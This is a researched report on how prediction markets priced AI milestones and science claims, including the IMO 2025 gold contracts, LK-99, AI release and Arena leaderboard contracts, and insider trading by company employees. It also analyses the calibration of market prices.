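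Just before the Olympiad, Epoch AI published a forecast that gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. Epoch AI treated the time limit as unimportant, but the contract required AlphaProof to meet it. If Google had an 80% chance of releasing a result and AlphaProof an 80% chance of finishing in time, the probability of a "yes" outcome was 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 45%. Traders' prices of 38% to 45% were close to this estimate based on a specialist forecast.

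Traders probably gave too little weight to language models, whose scores were low but rising quickly. By July, the best publicly available models solved two of the six USAMO problems, and Google had announced that Deep Think, an unreleased version of Gemini, solved a third problem, of medium difficulty. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had shown, with its jump on FrontierMath, how far an unreleased model can be ahead of the models outsiders have tested. Even so, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve one of the two hardest problems or find a truly creative solution.

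On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Solving five required solving at least one of the two hardest, which Epoch AI had given a chance of 5% or less. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. The model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. By 22 July, Google had also reported a gold-level score.

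Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the result relied on recent techniques and surprised even many of his colleagues, so outsiders could hardly have known it was coming. A price near 40% was therefore a defensible estimate from public information, although some traders helped push the price there by selling for poor reasons.

### How the Manifold contracts settled

After OpenAI's announcement, the older contract rose to 93%. The remaining 7% partly reflected doubt about whether Christiano or Yudkowsky would accept the claim. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the claim didn't yet meet the bet's standards. Christiano later confirmed that it did, and the contract paid out.

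Before the Olympiad, he had explained how he would decide. The developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems, and partial credit didn't count. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If a company didn't say how long a very large computation had taken, he would assume it had broken the time limit. These details mattered because OpenAI had organized its own grading.

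A small Manifold contract on the same Olympiad, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), settled the other way. It required an AI that at least some people outside the company could use before the contest. The contract's creator resolved it No on 29 July because publicly available models had scored far below gold in tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates AI on new contest problems. A trader cited a paper that reported a much better result with clever prompting, but the creator objected that the researchers had given the model hints.

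### What Kalshi and Polymarket were betting on

In the spring of 2025, a Manifold trader noticed that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another replied, roughly correctly, that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI.

Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* traded at about 30 cents. Its title and short summary described an AI winning gold at the Olympiad, but under the official terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, it paid out only if someone won the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). The IMO Grand Challenge is the open-source challenge that Yudkowsky had complained about. AIMO is a separate competition backed by XTX Markets, a trading firm.

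NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) describes AIMO as a $10 million competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, that attracted more than 4,000 teams in 2026. AIMO doesn't simply reward the first company to announce a gold-level score. A Manifold trader noted in 2025 that the entries were open-source efforts and that AIMO's problems were then a level easier than the real Olympiad's.

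If a gold-level score had a 70% chance and Kalshi traders had read the terms, their price of 30 cents implied about a 43% chance that an AI with such a score would also win one of the two competitions. A Metaculus poll limited to open-source AI is consistent with this. In March 2025, the median forecast for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 2026, so forecasters thought success by the end of 2025 was less likely than not.

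Polymarket's contract had a similar problem. Its rule first set the condition for payment as any AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by the end of 2025, but then named the Grand Challenge and AIMO as the sources that would settle the contract, with a win in either counting. According to Struct, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on it. In the last recorded trades, around the deadline, Yes cost 0.1 cents and No cost 99.9 cents.

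Those prices imply that the contract settled at No, five months after OpenAI and Google reported gold-level scores. OpenAI hadn't released its model, let alone published it as open source, and said it would not release anything that skilled for several months. A trader who bought Yes because AI could now win gold lost the whole stake.

The mistake was easy to make because the first sentence of Polymarket's rule could mean either a gold-level score, which AI had achieved, or an actual medal, which only student contestants can receive. The named sources added a third possible meaning, and readers could not tell from the title which one decided the payout.

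### The 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 with the same rule. According to Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, it traded at 78 cents in late April. Trades in April and May ranged from 57 to 82 cents, and the price was again 82 cents in June.

This is hard to explain if traders knew what had happened to the previous contract. One possible reason for optimism was that open-source models were rapidly closing the gap with companies' private systems on tasks for which researchers agree on a test, as Frieder (2025) reported in *AIMO Remarks*. It is at least as likely that many buyers read only the contract's title.

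In June, Struct counted only 99 traders and about $6,000 of trading since the listing. The price of Yes rose from 70 to 81 cents in about a day on purchases of around $100. One account took the No side of many of the trades that spring, including 221 contracts at 23 cents. It paid about $51 for them and would receive $221 if the contract settled at No.

By August, a month after the 2026 Olympiad, traders in Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* put the chance at 15%, down from 82%, with about $10,000 traded in total. The most likely explanation for the fall is that the Olympiad had passed without either named source declaring a winner. AI systems' mathematical skill can't explain it, because their FrontierMath scores had continued to improve.

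### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance. All confirmed superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure, so one that worked in an ordinary room would be very valuable. On 23 July 2023, three researchers in South Korea posted a paper claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. According to *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* (2023), they claimed it does so below 127°C.

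Within days, laboratories and amateurs were trying to make the material, and videos of small fragments that seemed to float above magnets spread on social media. These videos should have moved the price only a little, because they were almost as likely to appear if the claim was false as if it was true. Superconductors float above magnets, but magnets also repel some ordinary materials, and a fragment that lifts only at one end may just be magnetic.

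Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* reports that the two biggest contracts were within one percentage point of each other on 31 July. It took this as a sign that the markets were working, since nobody had an obvious starting estimate for such a claim. But the prices could also have agreed because traders can copy them from one platform to another, and because people on both had watched the same videos.

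The forecast was much lower on Metaculus, where the question was whether the first replication would succeed, while the large markets covered any replication. A careless first attempt could fail even if the material worked, so the lower forecast did not necessarily reflect more doubt about the physics. On 29 July, Metaculus users opened *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023), a question on whether anyone would publish a replication attempt before 4 August. Their forecast was 52%, and the question resolved Yes on 1 August.

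Prices peaked in the 40s on Manifold and reached the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi. In August, many laboratories failed to find superconductivity, and researchers traced the material's odd behavior to impurities and ordinary magnetism. By 28 August, prices had fallen to 5–10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023).

Traders could keep betting until the end of 2024 on Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), which eventually drew 6,600 traders and Ṁ55 million in volume. The price had fallen to 3% by September 2024 and 1% by December, and the contract settled at No on 2 January 2025. Its creator had expanded the rules on 5 August 2023, at the height of the excitement, to cover cases such as a laboratory adding other materials to the recipe. Some of the price movement around that date may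 therefore reflect the new rules rather than the experiments.

### Did traders ignore the physicists?

A month after praising the markets, Astral Codex Ten concluded that they had been "dumb". The best physicists its author knew had doubted the claim from the start, and he thought prices had followed media excitement instead. On Manifold, the largest bets on No came from people with strong forecasting records and from well-known figures such as Yudkowsky. As far as he could tell, the people behind the largest bets on Yes neither had strong records nor were well known.

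He had expected Manifold's play money to be part of the reason, but traders on Polymarket and Kalshi had made the same error with real dollars. He thought the error persisted because skeptics didn't bet enough. He had bet Ṁ10,000 on Manifold and $100 on Kalshi, and would have bet more if Kalshi had accepted his deposit sooner. He made $30 in real money.

If a price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, a price of 45 cents means that skeptics who put the chance at 10% and enthusiasts who put it at 80% each had half of the money. A skeptic could then buy No for 55 cents and expect to get back 90 cents on average. Few investments offer such a high expected return, so either the skeptics had little money on these platforms or they were less sure than they later remembered.

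The case against the traders is persuasive but incomplete. Events accurately priced at 45 cents fail to happen 55% of the time, so the outcome alone is weak evidence that the traders were wrong. The physicists' doubts are better evidence, but the blog reports them secondhand and after the fact. The author's own bets are stronger evidence because he made them before the answer was known.

### Experts and visible evidence

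Traders relied heavily on public evidence in both cases. With LK-99, they saw videos and excited posts, which were more encouraging than the experts' private opinions. Before the Olympiad, they saw weak proofs from released models, while OpenAI was working on a much stronger model. Prices near 45% were too high for LK-99, if the physicists were right, and perhaps somewhat too low for the Olympiad.

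Following the experts would have improved the LK-99 price, but on the Olympiad, the traders who started at 40% to 58% were closer to the result than Christiano. He had competed at the Olympiad in 2008 and gave AI only an 8% chance of gold. His first guesses had been even lower, and he raised them after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He later described those guesses on Manifold as a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are for a machine. He thought this bias and a wish to stay consistent had also lowered his final figure somewhat. Progress in mathematics had also been faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his forecasts.

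The experts' knowledge may explain the difference. Physicists understood why a floating fragment proves little, and they remembered earlier claims of room-temperature superconductors that had failed. Nobody had comparable experience of AI at the Olympiad, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was essentially no trend to extend. Specialist knowledge should help most when a result resembles many earlier ones, but two cases are too few to test this.

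Both cases are also unusual. People remember the Olympiad because the result came sooner than experts expected, and LK-99 because so many hoped it was real. Choosing famous surprises tends to make prices look inaccurate, but one of the two contracts priced near 45% paid out, about as many as one would expect if the prices were accurate. A peak price and a late-August price also can't show how quickly LK-99 traders responded to each failed replication.

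The wording of the LK-99 questions affected prices along the way but not the final payout, because no version could pay Yes holders once the material had failed. AI succeeded at the 2025 Olympiad, but Manifold's main contract paid Yes holders in full and Polymarket's paid them nothing, only because their rules differed.

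## What moves contracts on model releases and leaderboards?

OpenAI had a model with a gold-level Olympiad score in July 2025 and kept it private for months. A contract on that model's release would have depended on a few executives' decision, and news about its abilities would have mattered only if it changed their plans. A contract on the best AI model depends on what one web page shows at a stated hour. People who know a company's plans or have read the resolution rule closely can therefore have a bigger advantage in these contracts than people who understand the technology.

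### Before a launch

Hints from a company are strong evidence about when it will release a model. Suppose a contract pays if a company releases a model by Friday, and it trades at 40 cents on Thursday afternoon. The company posts a hint the evening before 90% of its launches, and on 5% of other evenings. A hint on Thursday evening then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and should raise the price to about 92 cents, while no hint should lower it to about 7 cents. These rates are invented to illustrate how a single post can move a release contract by about 50 cents without revealing anything about the model's quality.

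Björkegren noted that the price for the week of GPT-5's launch in August 2025 began to rise four days beforehand. The early rise alone isn't evidence of private knowledge. Someone may have leaked the date, but traders could also have guessed it from public hints.

The bets on GPT-5.2 drew more suspicion. In the week before OpenAI released that model on 11 December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. Four of them made over $13,000 in total, according to The Information.

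The price of a release contract can also be high when nobody outside the company knows the date. On 17 April 2026, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a contract on its release by 30 June stood at 96.9%, according to Miller's *OpenAI Executive Changes Impact Market Outlook for GPT-5.5 Release* (2026). Miller describes this as slightly down from 95% a week earlier, but 96.9% is higher than 95%, so the direction of the change is unclear. OpenAI's chief operating officer had just moved to special projects, and another senior executive was on medical leave. Few traders can have expected these changes to delay the model past June.

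If a launch was equally likely on each day that began without one, the June contract's price of 96.9% implied only about a 25% chance of a launch by 23 April. The launch could add just 3 cents to that contract, but it would have added 75 cents to a contract with a deadline of 23 April, priced at 25 cents. Someone who knows the exact date can earn far more on a short deadline. The bets on GPT-5.2 looked suspicious partly because the accounts chose a deadline only two days after the launch.

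### Trading on private knowledge

The best-documented case of suspected insider trading at an AI company involves search statistics. Google publishes Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches, and Polymarket offered contracts on who would appear in it. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with looking up the 2025 results in an internal tool and betting on them. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (2026) alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that his account, "AlphaRaccoon", risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

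The same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to Dubach (2026) in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. It is only a suspicion that those trades used inside information, since the charges concern the Year in Search results (National Law Review, *Keeping Tabs*).

OpenAI has confirmed that it dismissed an employee for using confidential information in bets on sites such as Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so the dismissal doesn't show that anyone at the company bet on GPT-5.2.

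Outsiders have found many more suspicious trades. Polymarket records every trade on a public ledger, under account addresses instead of names. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched this ledger for new accounts that placed unusually large bets on events at OpenAI. It flagged 77 positions held by 60 accounts since March 2023, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

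The browser bets are hard to explain as luck, although one person could have opened all 13 accounts, or a public rumor could have attracted several people at once. A good record of predictions is weaker evidence against luck. Dubach describes an AI search of Polymarket's data that found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates". But if 1,000 accounts each place six bets at even odds, about 16 will win all six by chance.

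High success rates can mislead for a similar reason. Dubach reports that about 85% of the trades flagged by Polysights, another detection service, won. Without the prices paid, this is little evidence of inside information, because contracts bought at 85 cents should win about 85% of the time even if the buyers have none. A better test would be to flag accounts first, then compare their later results with the prices they paid.

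### Company rules and the law

OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the company reminded staff of this rule when it disclosed the dismissal. The Information found in December 2025 that more companies were extending their bans on insider share trading to prediction markets.

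Google called the engineer's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies and placed him on leave. It said he had used a tool available to all employees, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Many people can therefore see information that would settle a contract, which makes a rule against betting on it hard to enforce.

American commodities law allows some trading on private information. Dubach gives the example of a farmer who legally trades grain contracts based on what he knows about his own crop. The usual test is whether the trader breaks a duty to whoever supplied the information. An engineer who has promised to keep a launch date secret breaks such a duty by betting on it, but someone who overhears the date in a restaurant generally doesn't.

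The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, has an anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, that covers such breaches. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading On Polymarket* explains that the commission modeled it on the rule prosecutors use against insider trading in shares. The commission sued the Google engineer the same day prosecutors announced the criminal charges.

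In September 2026, the engineer asked the court to dismiss the criminal case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports three of his lawyers' arguments. The lawyers say the bets were gambling rather than swaps, a type of financial contract that the commission regulates. They also say American law doesn't apply to an Italian citizen in Switzerland who used a non-American platform, and that the search results had no commercial value to Google.

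A ruling in another case has since weakened part of this defense. Prosecutors accuse an American soldier of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket from classified knowledge of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 26 October 2026, a court in New York refused to dismiss that case, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). The court held that commodities law covers the misuse of another party's confidential information, but left it to the trial to decide whether the contracts are swaps. The soldier is American and the government owned his information, so the ruling offers less guidance on the engineer's other two arguments.

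Enforcement has also spread beyond technology companies and the military. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a September case involving an employee of the accounting firm.

The platforms' own controls differ. Dubach writes that Kalshi bans insider trading, verifies its customers' identities and had completed more than 200 investigations in the year to February 2026. Polymarket's international site didn't verify identities, and its terms at the time didn't specifically mention insider trading. But its public ledger helps investigators, and the company says its cooperation led to charges.

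### Does inside trading improve prices?

Supporters of such trading argue that it makes prices more accurate. An employee who knows that a model will be released on Thursday might buy Yes on Monday, raising the price that everyone else sees. Other traders can spread the information further by copying the purchase. Dubach mentions programs that follow suspected insiders, one of which reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 around the operation in Venezuela.

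The Google case suggests that the gain in accuracy can be small compared with the insider's profit. If nearly all of the engineer's alleged bets won, a profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million means he paid an average of about 70 cents for each dollar he received. National Law Review says traders considered the outcomes unlikely, but at that average, much of the money must have gone to bets on outcomes they already expected. Other people could have learned little from those bets, and more from bets on real surprises. For example, according to Dubach, the account paid about 5 cents for a bet that the singer D4vd would be the year's most-searched person, when the market price implied a 0.2% chance.

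Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Dubach cites, accepts that insiders can make prices more accurate but argues that insider trading is a form of theft, because the employee profits from information that belongs to the employer. On this view, a more accurate price doesn't excuse the trade.

Another objection is that insiders drive other people away. Dubach quotes Zitzewitz as saying that prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function". In the classic model that Xi and colleagues use, if one order in twenty is informed, the gap between the bid and the ask is almost 5 cents around a price of 40 cents. If three orders in ten are informed, the bid falls to about 26 cents and the ask rises to about 55. An ordinary trader who thinks the contract is worth 50 cents then has no reason to buy, so the price no longer reflects that trader's opinion.

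Insider trading can also reward leaks and bad decisions. An employee who has bet on a launch by Friday gains if the company ignores a fault that would have delayed it. The public benefit of a more accurate release contract is modest compared with these harms, since people learn the launch date only a few days earlier.

### How Arena decides a winner

Arena gives each model a score that best fits the users' votes. If models A and B have scores *R*_A and *R*_B, the predicted chance that a user prefers A's answer is

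1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

For an 11-point lead, like that of Google's Carbon model, the formula gives an expected win rate of 51.6%. Distinguishing that advantage from chance with 95% confidence would take about 4,000 direct comparisons.

Arena's ranks allow for this uncertainty. Kalshi uses a version called Rank (UB), in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by more than the margin of error, so several models can share first place. Since a contract needs one winner, Kalshi and Polymarket both break ties by score. Traders can therefore win or lose money over a difference too small to affect Arena's ranking.

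If the scores also match, Kalshi picks the model with more votes, then the one released earlier, according to DeFi Rate. Polymarket compares unrounded scores, then uses alphabetical order. In August 2025 it broke ties in Arena score by alphabetical order alone, so a tie between Google and OpenAI would have gone to Google.

### Style control and the launch of GPT-5

Users tend to prefer longer answers with headings, lists and bold text. With style control on, Arena estimates how much these features influence votes and removes their effect from the scores. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one wins 55% of the votes only because its answers are longer. Its lead of about 35 points would disappear with style control on.

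OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the model took first place on Arena's default leaderboard, which had style control on. But Polymarket's contract for that month used the score with style control off, according to the rule in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* The contract resolved to Google, and Kalshi's resolved to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trader who correctly predicted GPT-5's launch date and its first place on the default leaderboard could still have lost their whole stake on OpenAI.

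People traded about $7.5 million on Polymarket's contract. Its rule specified which Arena setting would count. Once Arena had published GPT-5's scores under both settings, traders didn't need private information to avoid the mistake of buying OpenAI based on GPT-5's lead on the default table.

### Unreleased models and manipulated votes

Companies sometimes test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Traders who notice a strong new model may conclude that a launch is near, and can judge its answers before Arena lists a score. Anyone can use the site, so traders can gather this evidence without a leak. The evidence is still uncertain, because traders have to guess which company made the model, and the company may never release that version.

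Testing several versions and publishing only the best result can also inflate a score. If a company tests ten equally good versions and chance typically shifts each score by 5 points, the best score will be about 8 points too high on average. That is most of an 11-point lead, although the advantage should shrink as users cast new votes.

People could also manipulate the votes. If a model has won half of 10,000 votes against similar opponents, roughly 330 extra votes in its favor would raise its score by 11 points. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names until after each vote, but voters may recognize a model by the style of its answers. Arena can also discard suspicious votes. The risk is greatest when two models have nearly equal scores, because a small change can then decide a contract on which traders have staked millions of dollars.

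### From October to November 2026

The monthly results in DeFi Rate's records show how rarely the leading company changed:

| Month | Polymarket winner | Kalshi winner |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025–January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March–June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | none of the listed models |
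| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | none of the listed models |
| October 2026 | Google | none of the listed models |

The winning company on Polymarket changed only twice in 14 month-to-month comparisons, and Anthropic had won eight months in a row going into October. A forecast based on this record alone would have given Anthropic a strong chance of winning again. Traders already had Google at 70% by 13 October, so they must have given more weight to newer evidence.

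In November, a new model made little difference to which company led Arena's text leaderboard. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and six days later it ranked third, behind Google's Carbon and Argon. Neon gave Google another chance of finishing first, but Google already held the top two places. For holders of a Kalshi contract on Carbon, however, Neon was another competitor.

OpenAI's latest models had also just appeared on Arena's coding leaderboard. That leaderboard doesn't affect how the contract resolves, so their appearance mattered only as a sign that OpenAI might soon enter a strong model on the text leaderboard.

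Google's price of 97.25% on 24 November is close to what the past record implies. If the leading company changes in about one month in seven, the chance of a change in the last six days of a month is about 3%. The match may be a coincidence, because the estimate depends on only two changes, and monthly results miss any lead that a company gained and lost within a month.

On Kalshi, models without a contract won in three of the four months from July to October 2026. The July contracts all settled at No and had a volume of about $1.7 million by Kalshi's measure.

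### Reading these prices as forecasts of capability

The price of a ranking contract reflects a company's chance of being ahead, not the overall pace of progress. If every company's models improved twice as fast, the prices might not change. The ranking can also differ from the results of harder tests. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March and April 2026, but an Anthropic model released earlier in the year won every monthly contract from March to June. Arena measures which answers users prefer, and slow, expensive versions such as Pro may not have been included.

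The price of a contract on a model's release date contains even less information about the model's quality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, people who had bet on the date made money, but that month's ranking contract still resolved to Google.

When a company needs a new model to take first place, the price of its ranking contract depends on both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of releasing one this month, and the model would then have an 80% chance of leading the table. The contract should cost 40 cents. On release day the price should double to 80 cents, even if the model is exactly as good as traders expected. Only a move above or below 80 cents would reflect new information about how well the model is likely to do on Arena.

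## How accurate are the prices?

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a price was accurate, so researchers compare prices with outcomes across thousands of contracts. They find that prices match outcomes fairly well for contracts that settle within days, but less well for contracts with distant deadlines. There is hardly any such evidence for technology contracts specifically.

### Brier scores and calibration

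The Brier score is the average squared difference between the price and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't. A 70-cent contract scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it pays and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a market that priced everything at 50 cents would always score 0.25.

Prices are well calibrated when they match how often contracts pay, so about 30% of all contracts priced at 30 cents should pay. Well-calibrated prices can still be nearly useless. Suppose a market lists 20 contracts on AI milestones, all priced at 30 cents, and six of them pay. The prices are perfectly calibrated, but they give no hint of which milestones will happen. Their Brier score is 0.21.

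Now suppose ten of the contracts cost 50 cents and five of those pay, while the other ten cost 10 cents and one of those pays. Calibration is again perfect, but the score improves to 0.17 because the prices separate likely milestones from unlikely ones. In general,

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty, which is 0.21 here, is the score from pricing every contract at the overall payout rate. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each price group's payout rate and the overall rate. In the second case, the groups' rates are 50% and 10%, each 20 percentage points from the overall 30%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04.

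### Kalshi and Polymarket by subject

The broadest recent test comes from Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each period before settlement, Le estimated a number *b* that best turns prices into actual frequencies:

odds of paying = (odds implied by the price)^*b*.

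The formula estimates the true odds by raising the odds implied by the price to the power *b*, with a constant for any general tilt toward Yes or No. Readers can take prices at face value if *b* is 1, but prices are too close to 50 cents if it is higher. For Kalshi's political contracts, *b* was 1.83 between two days and a month before settlement. A 70-cent price implies odds of 2.33. Leaving out the constant, raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7, or a probability of 83%.

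The table applies the same conversion, without the constant, to other Kalshi contracts. The calibration error is the average gap between price and frequency over all periods.

| Subject | What 70 cents meant 1–2 days before | What 70 cents meant over a month before | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% | 11.7 points | 0.119 |
| Sport | 71% | 81% | 0.8 points | 0.185 |
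| Cryptocurrency | 74% | 76% | 0.7 points | 0.174 |
| Finance | 67% | 73% | 1.6 points | 0.156 |
| Weather | 69% | 76% | 1.6 points | 0.172 |
| Entertainment | 67% | 69% | 2.2 points | 0.160 |

Political prices had by far the worst calibration but the best Brier score. They were too close to 50%, but they separated winners from losers much better than prices on other subjects did. Readers could rely on them to see which side was ahead, but not for the exact probability.

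The political result may depend on fewer events than one would expect from the number of trades. Hundreds of contracts can depend on one election, and if most favorites win, the favorites' prices will all look too low. Le allowed for this by grouping contracts on the same event, which made the margins of error roughly 50 times larger than if every trade were independent. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, but many of its traders were betting on the same elections.

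Across subjects, *b* averaged 1.32 more than a month before settlement and 0.99 in the last hour. Prices were generally too close to 50%. The main exception was short-term weather, where prices in the last hours were too extreme, possibly because traders overreacted to the latest forecast.

Prices in Kalshi's political contracts were less accurate for larger trades. When someone traded a single contract at 70 cents, the event had about a 73% chance, but when someone traded more than 100 contracts at that price, the chance was about 81%. This may be surprising, since people with good information have reason to bet more. Le found no clear difference of this kind in sport, and the one in Polymarket's political contracts could easily be due to chance.

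None of the six subjects Le compared is science or technology. On Polymarket, technology launches fell into a category called "Other", which held 42.5% of the contracts, and Le left it out of the comparison. The figures for other subjects are not a safe guide to technology, because Le could not predict one subject's calibration well from the rest.

The study also excluded trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, so its results don't show whether a 3-cent contract on an AI breakthrough is overpriced.

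Data on technology contracts should improve with time. Polymarket opened about 58 times as many science contracts in 2025 as in 2024, according to *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a report by the anti-corruption research group ACDC. Most of the record is therefore very recent, and contracts with distant deadlines are the last to settle.

### Science questions on play-money sites

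Manifold has a longer record on mixed subjects. In the markets on outside events that Chen and colleagues studied, the final price was on average only 0.9 points too high. But the final price often comes after news of the outcome. For such markets created since the start of 2025, the Brier score was 0.062 at the final price and 0.183 one day after the market opened. The one-day score was only about a quarter lower than the roughly 0.24 that would have come from pricing every contract at the overall payout rate.

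A Brier score for Manifold is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows when the prices were recorded. This matters to anyone using a technology contract as an early forecast.

Two older projects ran markets on science and technology. The Foresight Exchange, a play-money website that opened in the 1990s, let people trade claims about scientific and social developments. *The real power of artificial markets* (Pennock et al., 2001) reported that the exchange's prices corresponded well to how often the claims came true. SciCast, which George Mason University ran from 2013 to 2015 with funding from an American intelligence research agency, offered questions on science and technology and used a version of Hanson's market maker. Both projects show that people will trade on such questions without real money, but they are weak evidence about today's AI contracts because their questions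 covered many slower-moving fields and their users were not risking cash.

Metaculus has years of AI questions, but it is a forecasting poll, so it records its users' judgment rather than prices. Its early FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was far too high, but one miss isn't enough to show whether its AI forecasts are well calibrated.

### Why distant deadlines distort prices

The price of a contract on an extremely unlikely milestone can stay too high even when no sensible trader believes it, because betting against the milestone can earn less than a savings account. Suppose the contract costs 5 cents, and a careful trader puts the chance at 1%. To correct the price, the trader has to buy No at 95 cents and wait. If the contract settles in two years, the trader can expect to receive 99 cents, while a savings account paying 4% a year would turn the same 95 cents into almost $1.03. Even someone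 certain that the milestone won't happen would expect only $1 from the contract.

The distortion grows with the deadline. The table shows how high the Yes price must be before a trader who believes 1% gains by buying No, first if the money earns nothing while it is tied up, and then if the platform pays 3.5% a year on it:

| Time to settlement | Position earns nothing | Position earns 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
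| 1 month | 1.3 cents | 1.0 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 2 years | 8.5 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 5 years | 18.6 cents | 3.4 cents |

Page and Clemen (2013) turned this argument into a model in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* Let β be the factor by which money would grow elsewhere before the contract settles. At a price *p*, a trader who cares only about expected profit buys Yes if their probability estimate is above *p*β, buys No if it is below 1 − (1 − *p*)β, and doesn't trade if it is in between.

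With 4% interest and two years to wait, β is about 1.08. At a price of 80 cents, traders then buy Yes only if they think the probability is above 86.5%, and No only if they think it is below 78.4%. The Yes threshold is much further from the price than the No threshold because Yes costs more and so ties up more money. Under fairly general conditions, this deters more potential buyers of Yes than of No, and the price falls toward 50 cents. When the price is below 50 cents, the same effect pushes it up.

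Page and Clemen examined more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets that had lasted over a month. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near settlement, but further from settlement, likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high. Traders could profit from these errors only if they accepted a low return.

The model's traders must hold every contract until it settles, which makes the problem look worse than it is, since real traders can sell early if the price moves their way. Other explanations fit the same pattern. People may overestimate small probabilities or enjoy betting on long shots, and traders with different beliefs and limited budgets can keep prices too close to 50 cents even a day before settlement. The evidence that prices are less reliable further from settlement is stronger than the evidence that tied-up money is the reason.

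Platforms have tried to remove the cost of waiting by paying interest. Kalshi initially paid 4.05% a year on cash and open positions. In November 2026, it listed a rate of 3.50% for eligible American customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in certain markets. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, the program began with political and geopolitical contracts such as the 2028 presidential election, so a long-dated AI contract may not qualify.

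Interest doesn't help much if traders compare a slow contract with faster bets instead of a savings account. A trader who expects to make 20% a year on contracts that settle within weeks has no reason to bet against a one-year contract priced below about 17 cents, even if they think the event has only a 1% chance of happening. Kalshi pays the same interest on the faster bets, so the comparison barely changes.

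Contracts on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in the following calendar year traded at 11 to 15 cents. Without interest on the position, a skeptic who could earn 4% elsewhere would buy No at 89 cents only if they put the chance below about 7%. The price could therefore stay at 11 cents even if most traders put the chance at 8%. A newspaper that reported "an 11% chance" would then have overstated their estimate by more than a third.

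### Markets against polls

A fair comparison between a market and a poll requires asking similar people the same questions at the same time. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues did this in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll. They compared the results on 261 geopolitical events over two years.

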